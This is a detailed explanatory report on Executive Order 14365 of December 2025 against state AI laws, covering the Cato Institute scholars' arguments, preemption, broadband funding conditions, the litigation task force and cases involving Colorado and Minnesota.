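# The Cato Institute on the December 2025 Executive Order Against State AI Laws

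## What the executive order does and how it came about

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told federal officials to sue states over their artificial intelligence (AI) laws, to withhold some federal money from states that keep such laws, and to work on federal rules that would override those laws. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, shared the aim of limiting state AI regulation but had reservations about pursuing it by executive order.

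### Preemption and executive orders

The US Congress and state legislatures often make laws on the same subject. When those laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives valid federal law priority over state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute. A federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but generally only where Congress has given it that power.

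An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch officials. It is not a statute, and any later president can revoke it. The lawyer Charlie Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the December order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Trump could instead direct officials to use powers they already hold, or that he believes they hold, in ways that make state AI laws harder to enforce or more expensive to keep.

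One of those powers is to go to court, where the administration's best-known argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this court-made rule, states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

### Two failures in Congress

Trump issued the executive order after Congress had twice declined to restrict state AI laws by statute. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, which the House of Representatives included in the 2025 budget bill. Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions that are mainly not about the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible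 for additional funds from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme.

The amount of money this put at risk was disputed. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the revised wording still held $42 billion in broadband funds hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On Bullock's narrower reading of the final drafts, only states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new money would have put their existing grants at risk.

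Opposition to the moratorium was broad, and much of it was Republican. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

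The margin probably overstates senators' opposition to preemption itself, since Cruz, who had written the provision, was among the 99. House Republicans kept looking for another bill to attach it to, and by November they were considering the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass.

While they did so, a six-page draft executive order leaked, dated 19 November 2025 and titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". News outlets described it first, then the newsletter Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of possible executive orders as speculation. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, responded that a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, "full stop", as Hendrix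 (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Hall was right about the law, but the draft relied on lawsuits, grant conditions and agency proceedings rather than preemption by decree, and its list of these measures was nearly the same as the one Trump later signed.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, expected that Trump might sign the order as early as 21 November, but Trump did not. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the delay came after the press reports and amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, but does not attribute the delay to any single cause.

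On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). By 5 December the executive order was under consideration again, according to three sources cited in Axios's *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Lawmakers released the bill's text on Sunday 7 December without a moratorium. The next morning, StateScoop (2025) reported, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would sign an order that week to create "one rulebook" for AI. He signed it on Thursday 11 December, saying that developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not be expected to seek approval from fifty.

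### What changed between the draft and the signed order

The final order differed little in substance from the draft. The White House cut the draft's most combative passages, including an attack on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to create safety protocols. The draft had called the law's premise, that AI might pose catastrophic risk, "purely speculative". Bullock took the deletion as a small but real signal and lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

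The signed order differs in a few other ways from the draft, which was reposted online as *Rumored Trump EO*. The draft would have cut off broadband money to states with any AI law on the Commerce Department's list, while the signed order refers to "onerous" laws on the list. The White House also allowed Commerce to name state laws that help AI innovation and added exceptions to the legislative recommendation, which had none in the draft.

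### The provisions

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, has nine sections. The first makes three complaints about state AI laws: they form a patchwork of fifty regimes that is hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Trump names one law, a Colorado statute against "algorithmic discrimination", which he argues may force AI models to give false results. He also concedes that the lasting answer is a national standard made with Congress, and presents the order's other measures as a stopgap until one exists.

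Officials are to judge state laws against the policy in Section 2, a single sentence that commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Almost any regulation imposes some burden, so officials have wide discretion to decide which state laws conflict with the policy.

The instructions follow in sections 3 to 8. The calendar dates below count forward from the day of signing.

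| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Establish the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice on BEAD funding | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All executive agencies | Review discretionary grants | None |
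| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on deception | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation | None |

Section 3 requires the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on another ground the Attorney General identifies. The department chooses which cases to bring, but a judge must agree before a state law is struck down.

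The Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the Task Force. The evaluation must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also list state laws that promote innovation. The order doesn't define "onerous" or "truthful outputs", so the department must decide what both terms mean.

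This list identifies cases for the Task Force and determines which states lose broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline runs from its publication. If Commerce publishes the list late, much of the other work under the order will be late too. The broadband notice depends on the list, but both are due on the same day.

**Broadband money.** Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet access. In June 2025 the administration restructured the programme to cut its costs and withdrew approval for state plans to spend BEAD money on anything other than building networks. That left more than $21 billion, by Bullock's figure, in what officials call non-deployment funds. Under section 5(a) Commerce must issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That phrase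 leaves open how much money, if any, the department can withhold. Bullock reads the threat as broader than the last version of the moratorium, because a state can be exposed to it without accepting any new money.

**Other grants.** Section 5(b) requires agencies to review their discretionary grants, where they have some choice over who receives the money, and determine whether they may attach conditions about AI laws. It leaves the result of that review open. Under such conditions, a state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already has one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. By Bullock's figures, Washington distributes about a trillion dollars a year to state and local governments, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. The section also covers laws that the Task Force has challenged, so a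 lawsuit could put a state's grants in question long before a court ruled on it.

**A federal disclosure standard.** Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" national rules on reporting and disclosure for AI models. Such rules would override conflicting state laws, but the commission could decide against adopting them and still comply with section 6. Bullock thinks the likely targets are transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the safety of advanced models.

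**"Truthful outputs" and deception.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 rests on the argument that if a state law makes a developer alter a model's truthful answer, the altered answer could mislead the customer, which the federal ban forbids. The developer cannot obey both laws, so the federal one prevails. Trump requires the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when this happens, and the wording assumes that it sometimes does. In that respect section 7 is stricter than section 6, which lets the FCC conclude that no standard is needed. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own, but companies or the government could later cite it in court.

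**The legislative recommendation.** Section 8 assigns the President's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, at the time David Sacks, and his science adviser to draft a proposed federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The White House released a framework for such a law in March 2026. The drafting is mandatory, but Congress has no duty to act on the result. Three subjects are off limits, so the proposal may not override otherwise lawful state laws on:

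- child safety
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI

A fourth entry, "other topics as shall be determined", lets the White House add to the exceptions.

These exceptions bind only the drafters of the legislative recommendation. Nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. At the signing, Sacks promised that the administration would not do this, saying of children's safety, "We're not pushing back on that" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). Officials could change how they use this discretion without amending the order.

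### The Cato Institute and its scholars

The Cato Institute, founded in 1977, describes its principles as individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. The order puts those principles in conflict because it restrains state regulators by expanding what a president does on his own. Cato's post on the signed order called it "a positive step" but conceded that the approach was "not perfect".

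Three Cato Institute scholars have written on the subject. Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy, works on emerging technology and the administrative state. She has also testified before Congress and state legislatures, according to the institute's page *Jennifer Huddleston*.

Kevin Frazier is an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, a part-time post he holds while leading the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. The Cato Institute (2026) announced his appointment on 6 February 2026, eight weeks after the signing, and still listed him in the post that July. Juan Londoño is a policy analyst at the institute, according to its page *Juan Londoño*. He came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, where he was chief regulatory analyst. The American Spectator's *Juan Londoño* page gives that title with his July 2025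 article on the moratorium.

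## Why Cato objects to state AI laws, and where it leaves room for the states

Huddleston appears to have written the Cato Institute post that set out the case against state AI laws in about late November 2025, after the draft order leaked and before Trump signed the final one. Its author mentions writing about energy with a colleague, Travis Fisher, and the Institute for Energy Research quotes Fisher and Huddleston on AI and the power grid. The post concluded that preemption would probably have to be part of the solution and should come before a patchwork of state laws causes problems.

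### The patchwork argument

She argues that AI is "almost always a matter of interstate, not intrastate, commerce". A company may train a model in one state, run it on computers in a second and sell it in all fifty. She therefore considers AI an inherently federal issue.

If states regulate such a product separately, the seller has to learn and follow each state's rules. A start-up can't spread the legal costs over many customers as a large company can, so Huddleston expects small firms to suffer most, even when their products would harm nobody. She applies the same reasoning to permissive laws. Some states offer regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try out a product under relaxed rules, but unless states recognise each other's approvals, the company would have to apply separately in each state.

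She worries most about state laws on how developers build AI models. A developer that cannot meet one state's requirements might withhold its product from the whole country. She also thinks many such laws are unnecessary because laws that apply whether or not anyone uses AI already cover harms such as fraud and discrimination. She argues that in most of these cases the problem is the person misusing the technology.

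When Huddleston wrote, states had considered over 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 160 laws. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from another free-market think tank, gives higher figures for 2025: over 1,200 proposals and more than 180 laws. Totals for 2026 are less reliable. A blog post, *US States Pass AI Laws Despite Federal Pushback* (2026), reports 1,561 bills in 45 states by March. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a trade association's press release from 1 December, says that nearly every state with a legislative session introduced AI bills but gives no total.

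These counts are a poor measure of the burden on companies. Most bills never pass, and Huddleston's 160 laws include some that only commission studies of AI's potential impact.

She offered more evidence on costs two months earlier, when the Justice Department and the National Economic Council asked for examples of harmful state laws. Huddleston (2025), in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, drew most of her figures from data privacy, where at least 19 states had passed general laws. She cited:

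- tens of thousands of dollars in extra compliance costs for a small business
- a think tank's projection that the privacy patchwork would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032
- California's own estimate that initial compliance with its privacy law could exceed $55 billion

Privacy law is a reasonable analogy, but none of these figures measures the cost of an AI law. The California estimate also covers only one statute, and a federal law with the same requirements would cost companies at least as much. The estimate is therefore better evidence against strict regulation than against differences between states.

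Opponents of preemption doubt that those differences are a serious problem. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) compares AI with other consumer industries and says the patchwork complaint "rings hollow". The R Street Institute rejects such comparisons because AI affects interstate commerce and speech much more than older technologies did. Data on what AI laws cost firms of different sizes would help settle this, but they are scarce even where a law is close to taking effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses.

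### Interstate and intrastate matters

Huddleston would still give states a role in AI policy. She assigns model development, computing power and other general aspects of the technology to the federal government. States could set safeguards for their own agencies' use of AI and for the data they collect. They could also amend existing laws to permit AI, or to make clear that using it does not excuse an offence. In her September comments, she also assigned government procurement and police use to the states.

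This division rests on two tests. The first is whether the law governs something inside the state, and the second is whether it singles out AI. An ordinary fraud statute passes the second test even when the fraud crosses state lines. Four cases show how well the tests work.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is Huddleston's main example of a law that goes too far. She calls it "model-level" regulation and contrasts it with rules for specific applications, such as hiring. That description is mostly wrong. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the act covered "high-risk" systems, which make consequential decisions or are a "substantial factor" in them. Those decisions included hiring. The main duties therefore depended on how someone used a system, not on how a developer had trained its model.

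The label has some basis. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the act imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems. A developer in another state could have owed that duty for a product it sold nationwide.

The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original act's start date. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the change to scrutiny of the original act by the federal government and Polis himself. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps requirements for transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties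 of up to $20,000 per violation. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) gives the new law's effective date as 1 January 2027, and the state's October draft rules kept that date. Enforcement will probably start later because, according to LawFuel, a court stay in a case involving Elon Musk's company xAI covers the new law as well as the one it replaced. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI will file only after the state finishes its rules.

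The replacement is hard to classify under Huddleston's division between state and federal matters. The person refused a job or a loan is in Colorado, but the software that influenced the decision may be sold everywhere. She does not explain which of these facts should count.

California's SB 53 fits the phrase "model-level" much better. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever customers later do with them. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because SB 53 regulates model development and uses a computing-power threshold, Huddleston would leave its subject to Congress. But her concern for small firms hardly applies, because few start-ups could afford to train such a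 model and the revenue threshold exempts them from the heaviest duties.

SB 53 supports her prediction of a patchwork more clearly. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws for the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their requirements are similar but not identical. Illinois also requires independent audits of certain large developers, as Jones notes.

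A rule on state agencies' own use of AI is the easiest of the four cases. A state that orders its police to disclose when they use AI is managing its own employees. Section 8 of the order also exempts this subject, and Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that such rules are "entirely permissible". That is slightly too confident, because the exemption does not bind the Task Force. State purchasing rules can also affect people elsewhere, since a vendor may change its product for every customer to keep a large state's business. But courts give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators, so Huddleston's view here is broadly consistent with the law.

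The last case is a fraud statute applied to a deepfake. If a criminal clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to wire money, a prosecutor can charge the criminal with ordinary fraud, no matter where the developer built the voice model. R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI as they would "in any other context".

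Other deepfakes do not involve fraud. A clone of a singer's voice, for example, may take work away from the singer without tricking any listener out of money. Tennessee passed the first state law to protect musicians from unauthorised AI voice clones, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* suggests that the moratorium might have made such a law impossible.

It is also unclear which laws are generally applicable. Adding the words "including by means of AI" to a fraud statute probably keeps the law general, but doubling the sentence when the fraudster uses AI may not. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), from the legal research institute LawAI, found no cases that do much to clarify what the term would mean for AI preemption, and predicts that courts will take years to settle it.

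### The constitutional argument

Beyond the policy argument, Huddleston made a constitutional one in her Cato Institute post on the signed order. She thought the order signalled a "potential reinvigoration of the Commerce Clause" in judging how state technology laws affect conduct outside the state. She referred readers to earlier work on privacy. In *Potential Constitutional Conflicts in State and Local Data Privacy Regulations*, Huddleston and Adams (2019) asked whether new state and local privacy rules restricted free speech, violated the dormant Commerce Clause or conflicted with federal law. They reasoned in part that "data transmissions do not obey borders", so one online action can involve several states. Huddleston later quoted this reasoning in the Mercatus Center's *Considerations for North Dakota regarding Consumer Data Privacy Policy*.

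Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce and also implies a limit on the states. The interstate character of AI is a good reason to think that Congress may regulate it, but a much weaker reason to think that states may not, because most products cross state lines and states regulate many of them.

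The main obstacle to the stronger claim is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers in other states. Two farm groups sued. They accepted that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that it would force producers across the country to change their methods, because keeping California's pork separate was impractical. They claimed that a state law was almost automatically invalid if it in practice controlled commerce in other states.

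All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read the older cases as concerning discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and observed that many ordinary state laws influence behaviour beyond the state's borders. This is a serious problem for Huddleston's argument, because the farmers made nearly the same complaint as she makes about AI models. They objected that one state's rules would determine what companies produce for everyone, and the Court held that this was not enough to void the law.

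The Court left another test in place. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), judges can strike down a law that does not discriminate if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this test too, by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices saw no substantial burden, while others thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Six justices still accepted that courts may do such balancing. A challenger could therefore argue that SB 53 costs developers a great deal and benefits Californians little. But plaintiffs rarely win under *Pike*, and the judge would have to put a value on a lower chance of catastrophe.

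The Court left one other opening for challenges to state laws when it distinguished California's pork law, which set conditions for sales inside California, from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. A state law regulating how companies with no business there train their models would be hard to defend. The argument is weak against SB 53, since several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California.

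Huddleston and Adams wrote more than three years before the 2023 pork decision. Huddleston's word "potential" in the 2025 post is important because reviving the Commerce Clause would now require courts to distinguish AI from pork or retreat from that decision. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warns that the administration's likely legal theories may face significant obstacles in court.

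Before Frazier joined Cato, he and Antoine Langrée, a student of law and transatlantic affairs, wrote *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, an essay FEE published in January 2026. It approaches state AI laws through the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Their model of a proper state law is a quarantine, which applies to people in one place and protects them from a known danger. They would ask whether an AI law stays within the state's territory and whether it rationally addresses a local problem.

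Frazier and Langrée conclude that Illinois's laws on AI in hiring are probably safe. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most vulnerable, because both laws regulate developers before deployment and offer residents protection that is "diffuse at best". Colorado's original duty to prevent discrimination might also have been too broad for the protection it offered.

This approach sorts state laws more precisely than Huddleston's and would allow more of them. The pork case is a problem for its geographical test, because California's law survived even though it changed how farmers in other states worked. The second test is lenient, since a legislature can usually show some rational link between a law and a local problem. The remark about diffuse benefits is more promising, but mainly as an argument for balancing under *Pike*.

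### The case for state regulation

Huddleston acknowledges the traditional defence of state lawmaking, that states are "laboratories of democracy". The argument is strong for a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate, because a mistaken state law affects fewer people than a mistaken federal one and is usually easier to repeal.

Colorado passed an ambitious AI law, delayed it partly because of its cost, and replaced it before it took effect. Defenders of state regulation can call that a successful correction, but critics can point out that companies faced two years of uncertainty over rules that never applied.

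Like Huddleston, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development. But it thought state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term. In September 2025, when it took this position, the few states debating rules for developers were mostly considering transparency, but Illinois's audit requirement now goes further.

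A second defence of state laws is that Congress has nothing ready to replace them. Blackburn argued against the moratorium that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Thomas Massie, a libertarian-leaning Republican congressman and a natural ally of Cato, opposed putting preemption in the defence bill as federal overreach, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). State legislators have not waited for Congress, and six months after the order they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

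Huddleston puts "failure" in quotation marks when she describes complaints about federal inaction, apparently because she sees restraint as a legitimate policy. Whether restraint is enough depends on how much existing law covers. It covers fraud well but does less about the risks that SB 53 addresses, because fraud and discrimination laws do not require a developer to publish safety plans or report a dangerous incident before anyone has been hurt.

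The remaining dispute is over large states. If a company finds it cheaper to build one product than several, it may follow California's rules everywhere, which in practice makes them a national standard. Huddleston objects that decisions about interstate activity should come from Congress or regulators it has authorised, "and not California or Texas". This is a fair complaint about democracy, because voters in other states have no say over Californian legislators. But her argument about cost is weaker if companies follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, because they then don't have to build fifty versions of a product. Both problems can exist together only where state laws conflict or each state adds its own paperwork. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment saw no state close to setting national policy for the whole AI industry, but California, New York and Illinois have since come closer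 to doing so for the most advanced models.

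## Whether a president can do this by executive order

A president may tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to prioritise and ask agencies to consider new rules. It is much less certain that those officials can override state AI laws, or punish states for passing them, without new authority from Congress.

### Cato's two assessments

In the Cato Institute post on the leaked draft, Huddleston expected several provisions to change little. Telling the Justice Department to consider suing states would give it no new powers and would only signal where it would direct its resources. Sending proposals to Congress would also have little effect.

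Two provisions worried her more. One had the FTC determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI. She accepted that such laws might harm speech but thought federal decisions about truthfulness would also harm it. The other tied BEAD money to state AI laws, which she thought resembled Congress's earlier attempts. She added that creating "legislation" by executive order "raises concerns regardless of the administration". She put "legislation" in quotation marks, which suggests she did not think Trump was literally enacting a law. She seems to have objected to his using an order to pursue what lawmakers had declined to pass.

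She also doubted that an order would achieve much. A later president could quickly revoke it, and state laws would stand unless courts ruled for the government.

Huddleston's second Cato Institute post, on the signed order, was more favourable. She called the order a positive step because Trump had recognised the danger of a patchwork of state laws and the interstate nature of AI. She repeated that a president could revoke the order, and noted that Trump himself might if his opinions changed. She also mentioned "specific uncertainties and concerns" about the instructions to the FTC. She did not repeat her objections to the broadband condition or to "legislation" by executive order, although Trump had kept the condition with only slightly narrower wording. The post is only four paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

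Neither post calls the order as a whole, or even its broadband condition, unlawful. Huddleston wrote of "concerns", and her strongest criticism was that an executive order would not last. Most of the detailed legal objections come from other organisations.

### Lawsuits against the states

The Justice Department can already sue a state whose law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, says in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the department must base such a suit on a federal statute or a constitutional provision, not on the order itself. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the power to sue is not a substitute for the power to make law.

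The best defence of the task force starts from the same point. Frazier argued in *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach* that Trump had given the Attorney General no new authority and had only made certain questions a priority. He signed the article as a University of Texas fellow, before Cato announced his appointment, so it does not represent Cato's position.

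If the task force is lawful, it still needs good cases. Bullock expects dormant Commerce Clause claims to fail against the state laws that critics cite most often, given the Supreme Court's pork decision. He also sees little promise in arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, because few of them deal with AI. Companies could bring those claims themselves, so he predicts "slim pickings" for the task force.

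The Brennan Center went further and judged virtually all state AI laws in effect to be on solid legal ground, partly because the industry's lawyers had not challenged them. The lack of challenges is weak evidence, since a company may leave a doubtful law alone when complying costs less than suing.

The department established the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, a day before the deadline. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the company xAI sued on 9 April to overturn Colorado's original AI Act. The department then joined the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

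The Justice Department's main argument concerned equal protection rather than interstate commerce. In its press release, the department alleged that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. Colorado required companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups even when nobody intends them, and exempted some discrimination designed to advance diversity. The department argued that a state may not compel or authorise companies to discriminate in this way. This argument avoids the pork decision, but the government can use it only against anti-discrimination laws, not against a safety law such as SB 53.

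No judge has ruled on this question. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the state's AI act on the same afternoon that the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit against it. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the intervention and the agreement within hours and suspended the deadlines, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The stay now also covers the act's replacement.

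The administration can point out that Colorado has enforced neither law. But the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the repeal. Governor Polis had long criticised the original act, and Bullock notes that Polis supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

In August 2026 the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. Its statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its view without becoming a party, cited the December order. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department objected that Minnesota defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, and said the state ban would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

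The ban took effect on 1 August, and a judge denied xAI's request to block it. The case continued, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, moved to dismiss it the day after the federal filing.

The Minnesota filing is hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise not to challenge child safety laws. The ban also protects adults, so officials can say it falls outside the promise. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's image generator had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. Bullock had warned in December that "child safety" was too broad and poorly defined for a blanket promise to work.

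In November 2026 the Justice Department formed another task force with a different job, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### Conditions on federal money

Huddleston's comparison of the broadband condition with earlier bills points to the order's most serious legal weakness. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend federal money. A grant to a state works somewhat like a contract, in which Congress offers money on certain terms and the state decides whether to accept. If an agency could add its own terms afterwards, a president could use money approved for one purpose to get states to adopt policies Congress never required.

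Courts ask whether Congress authorised a condition on federal funding. The Harvard Law Review essay says the condition must also be clear and related to the programme's purpose. Just Security, writing about the administration's July 2025 plan for AI, adds that the condition must not be coercive.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that withheld 5 per cent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court found the condition lawful partly because the drinking age affects road safety.

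The December order is weaker on both points because Congress did not enact the condition, and rules about AI have little to do with building broadband networks. Trump argues in the order that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock calls this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a transparency rule for AI companies would do little to stop anyone from laying cable.

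The failed moratorium makes the condition look even harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that Cruz would not have needed a bill if the Commerce Department could already impose such limits. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* that a president is not allowed to change the terms of grants to states after the fact. Supporters of the order can reply that Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has, but they would still have to find that power in the BEAD statute.

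The administration's best defence is that states may struggle to get a court to decide the question. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law states normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. Bullock explains that in suits under the BEAD statute itself, a judge can essentially overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this standard doesn't apply because withholding the money falls outside the statute altogether, but courts rarely accept this argument.

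A recent case suggests what would happen without those obstacles. The Department of Transportation tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, and several states sued. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. The claim of arbitrary action would probably be unavailable in a BEAD case, but the other two might still succeed.

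The order's threat to other discretionary grants is harder to judge because each programme has its own statute. Bullock expects most grants to be safe, but he thinks Congress may have given agencies enough discretion to withhold some for almost any reason.

A state might give in even if it would eventually win in court, because a lawsuit could delay its money for years. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out during the moratorium debate that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD funds. California and New York can afford to go without them. The threat to withhold funds is therefore weakest against two of the states whose AI laws draw the most criticism.

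The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws and its broadband notice were both over a month late by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). On 30 June Arielle Roth, who runs the Commerce agency in charge of BEAD, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). States can't know whether their laws count as onerous until Commerce publishes a list.

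The administration has used BEAD conditions against other state laws. In November 2026 California accepted its funding but disputed conditions affecting its net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state still wanted to enforce those rules. California may respond the same way if Commerce lists one of its AI laws.

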